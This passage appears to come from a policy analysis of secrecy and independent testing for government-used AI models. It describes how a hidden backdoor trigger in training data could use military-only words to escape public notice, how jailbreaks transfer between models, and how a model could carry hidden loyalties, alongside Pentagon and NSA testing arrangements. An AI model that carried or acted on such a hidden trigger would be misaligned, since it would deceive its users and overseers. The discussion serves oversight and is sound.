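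Heavy public use may not expose a hidden trigger planted in the training data, because an attacker might choose words that appear only in military documents and that the public would never type. Cleared testers who know the military's vocabulary are better placed to look for such a trigger.

Secrecy also helps protect a model, because attackers cannot practise on it without access, and jailbreaks developed on other models do not always work on it. Secrecy matters more for AI than for ordinary software, where developers can usually fix a flaw once somebody reports it. Nobody yet knows how to remove every jailbreak from a model, so publicising its weaknesses helps attackers for longer.

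But a secret system can also have flaws that its makers overlooked. The NSA designed the Clipper chip's algorithm and kept it classified. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at Bell Labs, got hold of a device that used the same system and found that a user could block the government's access without knowing the secret algorithm. The device checked a 16-bit code, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a computer could try them until one worked.

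The case for hiding the model is fairly good as protection against foreign spies, provided the government has many skilled testers of its own. It is much weaker for finding bias, hidden loyalties or misuse, because the people best placed to spot those problems may have caused them. A government could get some of the benefits of both secrecy and outside review by clearing a few outside researchers to attack the model on a secure site and requiring them to send their findings to Congress as well as to the department.

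### Federal testing in 2026

The Pentagon already tests the models it buys. According to Lin's order, the Pentagon and the cloud providers evaluate each new Claude model before approving it for use. They give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and people. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, so the organisations that test a purchased model are separate from the company that made it. If the Pentagon trained a model on its own computers, it could end up as the model's developer, customer and tester.

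The federal programme for testing frontier models is newer and mostly secret. Trump's June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Conner. CBS News reported that the White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September. The Information reported in November that officials were still withholding it (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

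The NSA has a key role in the testing programme, and its deputy director said the agency wants access to "all" models but did not say which companies take part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The NSA is a sensible choice for finding security flaws, since few organisations know more about breaking into computers. But it is also an intelligence agency that would use such models, so it has less reason to publicise a weakness it could exploit or a surveillance ability it wants.

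It is unclear whether the framework covers a government-built model. Its known terms concern companies about to release a model, and a classified model may never be released. The deputy director's reference to "all" models could include it, but that described what the NSA wants, and participation is voluntary even for companies. If the NSA did test a Pentagon model, one part of the Defense Department would be checking another. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested Kimi K3, would be more independent, though it also answers to the president.

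The closest precedent for a stronger rule is the Pentagon's office for operational testing. Congress created the office in 1983 because lawmakers did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons, and it reports its findings to Congress. Lawmakers could have a similar body test government-built AI. They would also have to protect that body from staff cuts, since Defense Secretary Hegseth cut the testing office's staff by about half in May 2025.

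The government's case against Anthropic suggests that a government-built model would need this scrutiny too. Michael called Claude a black box that might contain hidden biases, and the government's lawyers conceded that other AI models share that problem. A government that trains its own model would know what data went into it and who worked on it, which would help in tracing a fault, but its engineers still couldn't tell from the finished weights what the model would do.
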